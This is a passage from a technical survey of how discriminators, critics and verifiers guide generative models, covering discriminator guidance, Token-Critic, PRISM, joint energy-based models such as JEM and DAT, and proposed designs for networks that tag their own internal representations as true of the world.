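*Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces a judge that measures how far the model's output is from real data, which neither of the other two kinds of guidance does. The method uses this discriminator at every step of sampling, whereas earlier combinations of GANs and diffusion used one only in training.

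Preparing the discriminator takes four steps:

1. Generate a set of images with the finished diffusion model, about as many as there are real ones.
2. Draw batches that are half real and half generated, and add noise to each image at a randomly chosen level t.
3. Train a discriminator d(x_t, t) to tell the noisy real images from the noisy generated ones, using the usual GAN discriminator loss.
4. Freeze it.

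The generator never changes during this process, so there is no game between two networks and none of the instability that comes with one. For an ideal discriminator, d / (1 − d) is the density ratio between real and generated images at noise level t. During sampling, the gradient of its logarithm corrects the denoising direction:

corrected direction = model's direction + ∇ log( d(x_t, t) / (1 − d(x_t, t)) )

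If the model's own direction is ∇ log p_g at each noise level, adding ∇ log(p_data / p_g) cancels the p_g term and leaves ∇ log p_data, the direction for real images.

The one-dimensional example used for latent sampling, with generated samples centred on 0 and real data on 1, also applies here. With noise, the generated values still have mean 0 and variance 1, while the real ones have mean a_t and variance 1. The logit of the ideal discriminator is a_t × x − a_t²/2, and its gradient is a_t. The model's direction is −x, so adding the gradient gives −(x − a_t), the exact direction for the noisy real data. When a_t is close to 0, the noise makes the two distributions nearly identical, so the correction almost vanishes.

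This avoids the stale estimates found in DG*f*low, because the discriminator's gradient only supplies the difference between two fixed directions, and the discriminator has learned a separate ratio for each noise level. But the correction still needs the right strength. Doubling it in the example would move the mean to 2, as in latent sampling. Kim and colleagues tuned the weight and found that a middle value best balanced FID and recall.

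They also proved a bound on the remaining error. Under their assumptions, the distance from the guided distribution to the data is at most the original distance minus a gain, which is the amount by which the discriminator reduces the error in the denoising direction. The gain is zero for a discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere, because it has no gradient, while an ideal discriminator removes the whole error. The theorem doesn't guarantee a positive gain, so a badly trained discriminator could in principle increase the error.

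Unlike rejection, the method can produce images that the generator doesn't already make. In one test, the real data formed two clusters, at (10, 10) and (−10, −10), but the model alone led samples to (10, −10) and (−10, 10), so rejection would have had practically nothing to accept. The discriminator's gradient moved the samples to the right clusters. This works because noise spreads out both distributions until they overlap, which gives the discriminator a usable gradient between them.

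Kim and colleagues applied the method to several existing diffusion models:

| Dataset and model | FID without discriminator | FID with discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, EDM | 2.03 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-10, EDM with class labels | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| CIFAR-10, LSGM | 2.10 | 1.94 |
| CelebA 64×64, Soft Truncation | 1.90 | 1.34 |
| FFHQ 64×64, EDM | 2.39 | 1.98 |
| ImageNet 256×256, ADM with guidance | 4.59 | 3.18 |
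| ImageNet 256×256, DiT-XL/2 with guidance | 2.27 | 1.83 |

For comparison, a set of real ImageNet photographs held back from training has an FID of 1.68. For the last model in the table, the discriminator raised recall from 0.57 to 0.64 and lowered precision from 0.83 to 0.78, bringing both closer to the held-back photographs' values of 0.66 and 0.75. Class guidance had made the images too typical of their classes, and the discriminator partly undid this.

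In most of these discriminators, the noisy image first passes through the frozen classifier from Dhariwal and Nichol's work, which was trained on noisy images, and a small trainable network reads that classifier's features. FID also uses a classifier's features, so some of the gain could come from matching what such classifiers respond to. On CIFAR-10, the guided EDM model also improved slightly on a measure that doesn't use classifier features, the probability it gave to real images. Its average negative log-likelihood was 2.55, compared with 2.60 without guidance.

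For CIFAR-10, training the discriminator took ten minutes and generating the extra images took one hour, compared with 480 hours to train the diffusion model on an A100 graphics processor. Sampling takes more computation with the discriminator, because each step needs a forward and a backward pass through it. The method also helps less when the sampler takes few steps, since most of the error then comes from the size of the steps.

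The discriminator can also help turn one kind of image into another. A diffusion model trained on the target kind starts from a partly noised source image and removes the noise. To train the discriminator, Kim and colleagues labelled target images as real, and source images and earlier translations as fake. The discriminator's gradient then steers the sample away from the source and from typical translation errors, which made the results more realistic.

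### Choosing among unfinished images

The same ratio can be used to select images instead of adjusting them. *Correcting Diffusion Generation through Resampling* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a particle filter, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly replaces the poor ones with copies of the good ones. This is a different team from the one behind collaborative sampling.

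The sampler works on K unfinished images at once. It denoises each of them for a while and then draws K images from the population, with replacement. The probability of drawing an image is proportional to

φ_t(x_t) / φ_(t+1)(x_(t+1)),  where φ = d / (1 − d)

Dividing by the earlier ratio avoids counting it twice, because the previous round of selection already used it. Suppose two images both had a ratio of 1 last time, and now one has 2 and the other 0.5. Each draw picks the first image with probability 0.8, so both draws pick it 64% of the time, leaving two copies of it. The sampler then adds fresh noise to each copy and denoises them separately, so they don't stay identical.

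If the discriminator is ideal and the population size K is large, the images follow the distribution of real noisy images at every noise level, and the finished images follow the distribution of real photographs. If K is small, they follow these distributions only approximately.

Liu and colleagues argue that resampling suffers less than discriminator guidance from the errors caused by taking finite steps. Resampling also needs no backward pass and runs the discriminator at only some of the steps. They compared the two methods on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels and on FFHQ. When they counted only runs of the denoising network, discriminator guidance was competitive at small budgets and resampling had the lowest FID at large ones. When they also counted the discriminator's computation, resampling did better at every budget. Its best FID on ImageNet was 1.02, with four images in the population.

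In text-to-image generation, the trained discriminator mostly failed to detect when an image lacked an object mentioned in the prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, sometimes omits such objects, such as the glass in a scene of a cat looking at a drink. An ideal discriminator that receives the caption should detect the omission, because real photographs rarely lack an object named in their captions. But when people checked images for 100 captions from MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, they found 59.87% of the mentioned objects in ordinary Stable Diffusion images and 59.98% in images made with discriminator-based resampling.

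Liu and colleagues then combined a discriminator that ignores the caption with an object detector. At each selection, the diffusion model predicts the finished image in one step, and the detector looks for the objects in the prompt. If the glass is missing from that prediction, the image gets a lower weight. This raised the figure to 68.13%, but the FID was slightly worse than with the discriminator alone (24.03 against 22.91, measured separately). A narrower test such as object detection evidently catches some errors that a general judgement of realism misses.

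### Token-Critic

A single score for a whole image doesn't show which part is wrong. *Improved Masked Image Generation with Token-Critic* (Lezama, Chang and colleagues, 2022) presents Token-Critic, which scores each part separately.

A judge can guide sampling in MaskGIT, a generator that treats an image as a grid of tokens. An encoder turns a 256×256 image into a 16×16 grid of tokens, each one of 1,024 codes, and a decoder turns the codes back into pixels. MaskGIT starts with every token masked and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the most probable predictions, masks the rest and predicts again, typically for 8 to 16 rounds.

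In each round, MaskGIT samples every token independently. Suppose half the huskies in the data have two blue eyes and half have two brown ones. If MaskGIT samples both of a husky's eyes in the same round, each is blue with probability 1/2, so the eyes fail to match half the time. Each eye is plausible by itself, so the generator's own confidence doesn't reveal the mistake. MaskGIT also never changes a token after keeping it.

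Lezama and colleagues trained the critic by hiding a random part of a real image's tokens and having the frozen generator fill the gaps. The critic, a second network almost as large as the generator, receives the complete grid. It acts as a discriminator for each token, estimating whether the token came from the original image or the generator.

During sampling, each round goes as follows:

1. The generator fills every masked position.
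2. The critic scores all the tokens in the completed grid.
3. The sampler adds a little randomness to the scores, which shrinks over the rounds.
4. It masks the tokens with the lowest scores. The number to mask follows a fixed schedule that falls to zero.

If the critic gives a mismatched eye a low score, the generator can draw it again, now with the other eye in place. The critic doesn't receive the previous mask, so it can reject a token that survived several earlier rounds. Giving it the mask did not improve the results. *Masked Generative Modeling with Enhanced Sampling Scheme* (2023) attributes the method's strength to the critic scoring each token in the context of the completed image, whereas MaskGIT's confidence comes from the partly masked image.

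| ImageNet | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256×256, MaskGIT | 6.56 | 203.6 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 256×256, with Token-Critic | 4.69 | 174.5 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 512×512, MaskGIT | 8.48 | 167.1 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 512×512, with Token-Critic | 6.80 | 182.1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Each row shows the settings with the best FID. The gain is mainly in variety, since recall rose and precision fell at both sizes. The Inception Score also fell at the smaller size. Lezama and colleagues also varied the settings to trace the whole trade-off between the two measures. In that comparison, Token-Critic did better than MaskGIT even when MaskGIT had twice as many rounds to make up for the critic's computation.

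Token-Critic can also repair a finished image. Lezama and colleagues used it to score the tokens in MaskGIT's finished images, redrew the worst-scoring 60%, and then redrew fewer and fewer over nine rounds. The FID improved from 6.56 to 5.73 at 256×256 and from 8.48 to 7.64 at 512×512. These gains are smaller than when the critic guided sampling from the start.

During training, the critic scores tokens from both photographs and the generator. When the sampler makes an image from scratch, every token comes from the generator, so a high score can't mean that a token came from a photograph. A low score means that the token looks like the generator's typical mistakes.

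### Self-correction in masked diffusion

Language models can work in the same way. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of masked tokens and fills in several at a time, in any order, so it makes the same kind of mistake as MaskGIT. It also normally keeps each token it has chosen. *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind discriminator guidance) introduces PRISM, a method that lets such a model find and redo its own weak tokens.

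They had two objections to Token-Critic. It can only score a completed sequence, so the generator must first guess all the masked tokens in one step. Early on, this guess can be far from anything in the data, so the critic may be scoring a sequence that makes little sense. Token-Critic also requires an extra pass through a second network.

PRISM scores the tokens already in place and leaves the masked positions alone. The score of token y_i in a partly masked sequence y is

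g_i(y) = p( x_i = y_i | y with position i masked )

A token's score is how likely the true text is to have the same token in that position, judging only from the other tokens. In "I eat a apple strudel", the word "a" gets a very low score because almost every real sentence with those neighbours has "an" or "the". A correct word can also score low if many others would fit, as "school" might in "I … to school" while the verb is still masked. Kim and colleagues consider this harmless, since the model will draw another suitable word.

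To make a training label, the program masks part of a real text and the model fills one masked position. The label is 1 if the new token matches the original and 0 if it doesn't. Among training cases that end in the same sequence y with the same position filled, the share with a matching original is exactly g_i(y), because the model chose its token without access to the hidden one. A scorer trained to predict the label learns this share. An imperfect generator only affects which sequences appear in training, so with unlimited data the scores would still be correct.

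PRISM's labels differ from Token-Critic's when the generator happens to fill a gap with the original token. Token-Critic still labels that token as generated, though it is indistinguishable from the original, while PRISM labels it 1. PRISM's score therefore measures whether a token fits its surroundings, regardless of where the token came from.

Kim and colleagues also build the judge into the generator. They add a small output layer and fine-tune it together with the generator, keeping part of the original training loss so that the generator can still fill gaps. One pass produces both predictions for masked positions and scores for filled ones. The sampler masks some of the lowest-scoring tokens again and continues. Earlier methods that need no training choose which tokens to mask again at random or by the generator's confidence, which isn't trained to measure quality.

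Kim and colleagues report improvements on Sudoku, on text from a model with 170 million parameters, and on programming with LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters. After less than 500 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, LLaDA did better than the alternatives they tested on two standard sets of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval. They also mention masked diffusion models from 2026, with 16 and 100 billion parameters, that appear from their code to learn a full set of token probabilities for each filled position instead of a single score.

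### Searching with verifiers

More denoising steps improve a diffusion model's images only up to a point. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) proposed using extra computation to search for better starting noise. The search needs a verifier to score the results and an algorithm to select what to try next. No combination of verifier and algorithm worked best for every task. Verifiers have biases, so a search can end up with images that score well but suit the user less well.

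*TTS-VAR* (2025) applies this kind of search to models that generate images autoregressively. It describes the verifiers as reward functions, which score how good an image is by some chosen standard, not whether it is real. Other verifiers check for something narrower. *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) describes one such system, ELECT. After about 40 of 100 denoising steps, ELECT checks whether the edit has left the background unchanged, and it continues only with promising starting points.

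Stopping early saves computation, but most verifiers have learned to score only clean images and are unreliable on noisy ones. One solution is to finish a preview of the image in a few steps and score that. A better preview takes more steps, so the search can try fewer candidates with the same computation. Classifier guidance and discriminator guidance avoid the problem by training their judges on noisy images.

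### What each judge reads, and what its score changes

| Design | What the judge reads | When it runs | Where its score goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance | The noisy image and its noise level | At every denoising step | Its gradient shifts the next step |
| Classifier-free guidance | No separate judge; the generator reads the noisy image with and without the label | At every denoising step | The difference between the two predictions shifts the next step |
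| Discriminator guidance | The noisy image, usually as features from a frozen classifier, and the noise level | At every denoising step | The gradient of the logit corrects the denoising direction |
| Discriminator-based resampling | Each noisy image in the population, sometimes with its caption | At selected steps | Into the odds that the sampler copies or drops each image |
| Token-Critic | A full grid of tokens, including the generator's latest guesses | After each round of filling | To the sampler, which masks the lowest-scoring tokens |
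| PRISM | The partly masked sequence, through the generator's own network | In the same pass as the generator's predictions | To the sampler, which masks low-scoring tokens again |
| Verifier-guided search | Finished images or previews of unfinished ones | After a complete run or at a checkpoint | To the search algorithm, which chooses the candidates to continue or the noise to try next |

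## Can one network both generate and judge?

PRISM adds a small scoring layer to a generator, so the generator and its judge share most of their weights. An image classifier can both generate and judge images without an extra layer. Its output scores an image, and following the gradient of that score can turn noise into a picture.

### Classifiers that make their own counterexamples

In 2007, Tu built a generative model from a series of classifiers that learned to tell real images from ones the series had generated. *Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets* (Jin, Lazarow and Tu, 2017) replaced the series with a single neural network.

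Their method relies on the density ratio. Let a classifier compare equal numbers of real images and images from a reference distribution p_ref, and let q(x) be its estimate of the probability that x is real. For an ideal classifier,

p_data(x) = p_ref(x) × q(x) / (1 − q(x))

Jin and colleagues used random noise as the reference, so its density, p_ref, has a simple formula, unlike the density of a GAN's generator. The classifier therefore defines a distribution of images by itself.

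But a classifier that only has to separate photographs from noise learns little about photographs, because any smooth patch of colour gives the answer away. Training therefore repeats three steps:

1. Start from noise and change the pixels along the gradient of the classifier's logit, for example until the classifier accepts the image as real.
2. Add these images to the training set with the label "false".
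3. Train the classifier on the larger set.

On handwritten digits, the false images looked more like digits with each round. Jin and colleagues proved that the classifier's distribution never moves further from the real one if each new classifier improves on the last. In practice the formula is approximate, because it multiplies by a noise distribution that the false images in the training set don't come from.

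The purpose was to classify better. On CIFAR-10, without the usual cropping and flipping of training images, the error fell from 12.38% to 11.46%. Using plain noise as the false images lowered the error to 11.94%, so the classifier's own images account for about half of the gain. On handwritten digits, the error fell from 0.77% to 0.72%, but label smoothing, a simple technique that makes a classifier less confident, reached 0.69%.

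The introspective network was also harder to fool. Jin and colleagues altered digits to target an ordinary network, and of the 5,111 that fooled it, 3,134 (61%) also fooled the introspective one. When they targeted the introspective network instead, 2,079 (78%) of the 2,679 digits that fooled it also fooled the ordinary one. This suggests that the first result wasn't merely due to the alterations targeting the other network.

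Lazarow, Jin and Tu developed a version for image generation in *Introspective Generative Modeling* (2017). According to *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks* (2017), that approach typically needed a sequence of 10 to 60 classifier networks to produce good images.

*A Tale of Three Probabilistic Families* (2018), a review, describes such a classifier as "capable of introspection" because it can generate examples without a separate model. In psychology, introspection means examining one's own mental states. The network, by contrast, examines only images, and it receives the ones it made as pixels, like any others. It stops generating images once training ends, and Jin and colleagues' finished network classifies an image in the same time as an ordinary network.

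### Two uses for the same logits

An introspective network learns to score images by comparing real ones with generated ones. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) showed in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that an ordinary classifier's output can also measure how plausible an image is, whatever its class.

A classifier with K classes computes K logits for an image x, which we can write as f₁(x) to f_K(x). The softmax formula turns them into class probabilities:

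p(y | x) = e^(f_y(x)) / (e^(f₁(x)) + … + e^(f_K(x)))

Grathwohl and colleagues used the same logits to define a probability for each combination of image and class:

p(x, y) = e^(f_y(x)) / Z

As in other energy-based models, Z is an unknown constant that makes the total equal 1. Adding up over the classes gives the probability of the image itself:

p(x) = (e^(f₁(x)) + … + e^(f_K(x))) / Z

The image's energy is the negative log of the sum in brackets, or the negative log-sum-exp of the logits. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the softmax formula, so the classifier's predictions don't change. Grathwohl and colleagues called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM.

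Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, whereas log-sum-exp also depends on their overall level. Here are three inputs to a classifier with two classes:

| Logits | Class probabilities | Log-sum-exp | Probability of the input, relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88, 0.12 | 2.13 | 1 |
| (7, 5) | 0.88, 0.12 | 7.13 | 148 |
| (5, 5) | 0.50, 0.50 | 5.69 | 35 |

An input's plausibility is separate from the classifier's confidence about its class. Inputs with logits (2, 0) and (7, 5) get the same class probabilities, but the model treats the second as e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. An input with logits (5, 5) is equally likely to belong to either class, yet the model treats it as about 35 times as probable as the one with logits (2, 0), which it assigns to a class with some confidence.

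Grathwohl and colleagues wrote that they had found a generative model hidden in every standard classifier. Their formula applies to every classifier, but ordinary training does not train the hidden model to be accurate. The usual loss depends only on the class probabilities, which are the same for logits of (2, 0) and (7, 5), so it does not constrain the overall level of the logits. A JEM needs a second kind of training to make that level meaningful.

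### Learning from its own samples

The training goal splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

Ordinary classifier training maximizes log p(y | x). To increase log p(x), each update changes the weights to lower the energy of real images and raise the energy of images the model generates.

Suppose half the data are cats and half are dogs, but the model currently makes 80% cats and 20% dogs. Training pushes the energy of cats down with strength 0.5 and up with strength 0.8, so cats become less probable. It pushes the energy of dogs down with strength 0.5 and up with strength 0.2, so dogs become more probable. The pushes balance when the model makes equal numbers of cats and dogs.

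*Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation* (2016) interprets this kind of training as teaching a classifier to separate real data from the model's samples. If training succeeds, the samples should end up hard to tell apart from real data.

Grathwohl and colleagues drew the samples using Langevin sampling, which follows the energy gradient with some added noise. Each step takes about as much computation as one update of an ordinary classifier. They found that starting every chain afresh required at least 80 steps per update, which was too much computation. So they stored 10,000 unfinished images and continued some of them for 20 steps at each update, replacing 5% of the starting points with fresh noise.

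This saved time but made training less stable. Occasionally a stored image had a much higher energy than the rest, and its gradient was large enough to ruin the model. Limiting gradient size or ignoring unusual images either failed to fix this or made the results worse. Grathwohl and colleagues often had to restart from a saved copy with a different random seed, a lower learning rate or more sampling steps.

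The sampler was also approximate. At useful step sizes, the theoretically correct amount of noise drowned out the gradient, so developers used much less. The stored images caused another oddity on CIFAR-10, where recently started chains almost always showed frogs and old ones almost always showed cars. Because Z is unknown, developers could not directly measure how well the model fitted the data and had to look at samples to check that it was learning at all.

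### How well JEM worked in 2019

Grathwohl and colleagues compared JEM on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier, Glow, and two models that only generate images, SN-GAN and NCSN (an early relative of diffusion models).

| Model | Accuracy | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.76 | 38.4 |
| Ordinary classifier | 95.8% | – | – |
| Glow, adapted to classify | 67.6% | 3.92 | 48.9 |
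| SN-GAN | – | 8.59 | 25.5 |
| NCSN | – | 8.91 | 25.3 |

JEM was by far the most accurate classifier that could also generate. It was less accurate than the ordinary classifier mostly because it was trained without batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training by rescaling activations. The ordinary classifier was only 93.6% accurate when it was also trained without batch normalisation.

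JEM's image scores are less impressive. Its FID was much worse than that of either specialised generator, and its Inception Score was calculated from only the 10% of samples that the network classified most confidently. Without this selection, the score was about 7.8. The network was therefore using its class probabilities to filter its own output. Grathwohl and colleagues found that choosing samples with high p(x) instead did not reliably improve the scores.

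JEM's class probabilities were also better calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, an ordinary classifier was 74.2% accurate but badly overconfident. JEM was 72.2% accurate, and its confidence almost perfectly matched how often it was right.

A JEM can also adjust an image before classifying it. Grathwohl and colleagues ran up to ten sampling steps on images that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes. The steps tended to move these images back towards more probable ones, which the network could classify correctly. More steps made the network more robust, but for many sizes of attack it still did worse than classifiers trained specifically to resist them. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which uses JEMs to study a representation shared between classifying and generating, describes the same effect for arbitrary starting images.

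### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. An energy threshold looks like an easy way to reject such inputs, since they should be improbable.

Grathwohl and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, then tested them on CIFAR-10 images mixed with images from other datasets. The table gives the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image scores higher than a random image from another dataset, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

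| Score used | Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the image | Glow | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Probability of the image | JEM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Highest class probability | Ordinary classifier | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Highest class probability | JEM | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Flatness of the probability around the image | JEM | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Glow rated house numbers as more probable than images like those it was trained on 95% of the time. JEM rated the familiar images higher more often than not, but its plausibility score was worse at detecting house numbers than an ordinary classifier's confidence, which requires no energy training. On images of a single constant colour, JEM's plausibility score was right 51% of the time, compared with 99% for the classifier's confidence.

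An image can have a high probability density without being typical. Suppose each image consists of 3,072 independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The all-zero image has the highest density, but nearly every sample lies about 55 units away from it, because there are vastly more images at that distance. A density score would therefore rank the all-zero image highest even though it would practically never occur.

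Grathwohl and colleagues therefore measured how steeply the probability changes around an image, assuming that it changes quickly around untypical ones. This worked much better on images of house numbers than JEM's plausibility score, but it is only a rule of thumb. In the example with 3,072 numbers, the density is flat at the all-zero image, so this measure would wrongly rate that image as the most typical.

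### Joint models after JEM

Later work made JEMs more stable and improved their images. In 2021, Yang and Ji's *JEM++* gave the sampler better starting points and made batch normalisation and higher learning rates possible. Yin, Zhang and colleagues returned most directly to a real-versus-generated judge with dual adversarial training (DAT), the method they presented in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (2026).

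DAT keeps JEM's formulas but turns the log-sum-exp into a discriminator's output:

D(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(E(x)))

Here E(x) is the negative log-sum-exp, so it acts as a negative logit. The GAN discriminator loss trains the network to give real images a high D and its own samples a low D. In effect, this combines JEM with an introspective network.

The new loss weakens updates that would otherwise be too strong. It weights the update to a real image's energy by 1 − D(x) and the update to a generated image's energy by D(x). If a generated image has very high energy, D(x) is close to zero and the image has almost no effect, whereas in JEM training it could ruin the model.

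Yin and colleagues also changed how the network makes its samples. The network starts from photographs outside the training set, picks a class and changes the pixels in steps of fixed length, without random noise, to raise that class's logit. The classification part of training uses images altered to cause mistakes, which makes the classifier robust and keeps its gradients from growing out of control. Yin and colleagues reported that none of their training runs diverged.

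Several joint models have been compared on CIFAR-10, including SADA-JEM, a 2023 version of JEM that smooths the energy function, and EGC, which combines a classifier with a diffusion model. "Accuracy under attack" means accuracy on images altered by a standard set of attacks.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
| JEM++ | 94.1% | – | 38.0 |
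| SADA-JEM | 95.5% | 31.9% | 9.41 |
| EGC | 95.9% | – | 3.30 |
| DAT, 40 sampling steps in training | 91.9% | 75.8% | 9.12 |
| DAT, 50 sampling steps in training | 90.7% | 74.7% | 7.57 |

DAT is much more robust than the earlier JEMs, but EGC classifies ordinary images better than DAT and generates better images. Using more sampling steps in training improves DAT's images but reduces its accuracy.

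DAT is more competitive on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels. Yin and colleagues took a robust classifier with 198 million weights and trained it for about one more pass through the data. Its FID fell from 44.46 to 3.29, while its accuracy dropped from 78.25% to 75.78%. EGC had an FID of 6.05 and an accuracy of 78.90%, but its accuracy under attack was only 13.56%, compared with 56.40% for DAT. A specialised diffusion model, DiT-XL/2 with guidance, still made better images, with an FID of 2.27.

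These image scores benefit from a sampler that starts from real photographs, which already contain the textures and shapes of natural scenes. Yin and colleagues also chose the version of each model with the best FID and searched for the best number of sampling steps. They showed that training and sampling could start from pure noise instead, which produced reasonable but worse images.

The overall plausibility score, which is the log-sum-exp of the class logits, is a poorer guide for generation than the class logits themselves. On CIFAR-10, generated images had an FID of 9.07 when the sampler raised the logit of a chosen class and 20.57 when it raised the log-sum-exp.

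The GAN loss also changes what plausibility means. Yin and colleagues analysed an ideal case in which the sampler always reaches the lowest energy. D then ends up at 1/2 for every image that could occur in the data, and at 1/2 or below for all others. Every possible real image therefore gets a log-sum-exp of zero, however common or rare it is. Two real images that each have class probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 would both have logits of about (−0.13, −2.13), so the 148-fold difference in the earlier example could not arise. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this loss of information as a significant theoretical limitation, but suggest that real training, with its limited number of steps, may preserve some of the differences.

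DAT was also generally worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than RATIO, an older method that trains a classifier to be unsure about unrelated images. DAT's class probabilities were well calibrated on CIFAR-10 but overconfident on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) presents another joint model that uses energy to make a classifier robust. Images altered to fool a classifier tend to have higher energies than the originals, so training brings the energies of clean, altered and generated images closer together.

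### A discriminator made from two generators

JEM gets a generator out of a classifier, while *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (DDO, 2025) gets a discriminator out of a generator. DDO applies to generators that can calculate how probable an image is, which GANs cannot do.

Training starts with two copies of a finished generator. One stays frozen and supplies the generated examples, with probabilities p_ref(x). The other continues to learn, and its probabilities are p_θ(x). Together they define a discriminator:

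d(x) = p_θ(x) / (p_θ(x) + p_ref(x))

The discriminator d has the logit log(p_θ(x) / p_ref(x)), where p_θ is the learning copy's distribution and p_ref is the frozen copy's. DDO trains the learning copy with the usual discriminator loss, so that d is high for real data and low for examples from the frozen copy. The ideal discriminator is p_data / (p_data + p_ref). With unlimited capacity, the learning copy can match it only if p_θ equals p_data, which would also make it a perfect generator.

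The generator in the rejection sampling example makes 80% cats and 20% dogs, while the real data are half and half. At the start of training, the two copies are identical, so d is 1/2 for every picture. At the optimum, d is 0.385 for cats and 0.714 for dogs, as in that example. But this method doesn't need to reject any cats, because the trained generator makes equal numbers of cats and dogs.

*Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out the same objective in work on models that generate text.

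The discriminator isn't needed for generation. To keep it, a developer would have to store the frozen copy and run both models on each image. Even then, the discriminator would compare real data with the old generator's output, not the new one's.

### Plausible or real?

A real-versus-generated score compares two sources, while JEM's plausibility score estimates how probable an image is under one distribution. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that converting a real-versus-generated score into a plausibility score would require the generator's density.

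The difference is clearest far from both sources. In the one-dimensional example used for latent sampling, with generated values centred on 0 and real ones on 1, the ideal logit was x − 1/2. At x = 10, the logit is 9.5, which means odds of about 13,000 to 1 that the value is real. The odds are this high because 10, though extremely improbable under both distributions, is even less probable under the generator. An energy model of the real data would instead give it an energy of (10 − 1)²/2 = 40.5, compared with 0 at x = 1, marking it as highly implausible.

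The two scores also differ when generation becomes perfect. An ideal GAN discriminator returns 1/2 for every image, while an ideal JEM still distinguishes common images from rare ones. If 90% of the data are red digits and 10% are green, and the digits are otherwise alike, a green digit's energy is higher by log 9, or about 2.2. But a perfect JEM gives an image the same energy whether it came from a camera or from the model's own sampler, so the energy can't be used to tell which.

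Plausibility also reflects features that have little to do with realism. When Grathwohl and colleagues ranked JEM's generated images by plausibility, p(x), the top 100 all showed cars, although CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size. Within a class, the most plausible images had a centred object on a white background, while those with colourful backgrounds scored lower.

A JEM can score a photograph as easily as one of its own samples, since both are pixels. But its classifications don't depend on that score, which is the log-sum-exp of the logits. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so the network gives the same class probabilities for (2, 0) and (7, 5), even if the image with logits (2, 0) is far too improbable to trust. A developer who wants the system to reject such an image, or pass it to a person, has to add a rule that uses the score.

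Introspective networks, JEM and DAT all take an image's pixels as input. An introspective network judges its own images during training, and the results are used to update its weights. JEM and DAT can also produce a plausibility score after training. When JEM generates or adjusts an image, it changes the pixels using the gradient of this score, whereas DAT normally uses the gradient of a chosen class's logit. When either model only classifies, the plausibility score is unused unless a developer adds a use for it. DDO's implicit discriminator uses two copies of a generator to score real and generated examples. It runs only during training, and its score goes into the loss that updates the copy being trained.

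## Are there networks that judge their own internal states during use?

JEM and its relatives score only pixels, whereas a reality monitor would read a system's internal activity while the system takes in signals from the world. Two research groups have designed architectures for this but have not built them. The working systems are simpler: a small simulated agent that monitors its own memory, probes that read a language model's activations, and a planner with a discriminator for imagined events.

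### Epistemic tags

In *Engineering Sentience*, Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) aim to define a kind of sentience that engineers could build or deliberately avoid building. Hakwan Lau, one of the four authors, developed PRM. By their definition, an agent has "functional sentience" if its sensory signals have assertoric force and are "qualitative", meaning they carry information about how similar sensations are to one another, much as in the quality space of HOT-4.

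In the proposed design, a first-order network takes in sensory data, possibly with top-down signals, and builds representations layer by layer. Several second-order networks run alongside it. Each reads the activations of one layer and outputs the probability that the layer's representation is true of the world. Demin and colleagues call this probability an epistemic tag. A central system that reasons and chooses actions receives the tag together with a symbol, such as "yellow cat", that points to the detailed sensory data. The agent also has a "Reality Model", its current picture of the environment, which can conflict with the sensory data.

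These second-order networks would run during use, take the agent's own representations as input and attach each judgment to a specific representation. If the top-down signals included imagery, the judgments would also have to cover states with different origins, but the design doesn't require that.

The link between tag and belief is less well worked out. As an example, Demin and colleagues suggest that the central system choose the interpretation i with the highest value of

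f_i(S) × E(S)

where f_i(S) is the support for interpretation i of a sensory signal S, and E(S) is the signal's tag. Suppose the support is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "cushion". With a tag of 0.9, the products are 0.63 and 0.27. With a tag of 0.1, they are 0.07 and 0.03. "Cat" wins both times, because multiplying every option by the same number can't change which is largest. For the tag to matter, the system would have to compare the products with something else, such as a threshold or a rival belief in the Reality Model. The paper does say that other functions are possible, and it presents the whole design as a sketch.

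Its treatment of illusions is also puzzling. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the interpretation that the lines differ in length is supposed to keep winning even though its tag marks it as mistaken. But in PRM, a favourable verdict gives a perception its assertoric force. It would fit the theory better if the tag stayed high and the knowledge that the lines are equal came from the Reality Model.

### How a network could learn the tags

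The most direct way to train a second-order network is to show it examples for which the right answer is available. If errors come from random noise inside the first-order network, averaging its activations over time gives an estimate of the noise-free representation, though this would not remove a hallucination that stays constant. An agent can also get the answer from another sense, such as by looking to see whether a sound had a source. Movement can provide it too, because the view of a real object changes in a particular way when the agent moves.

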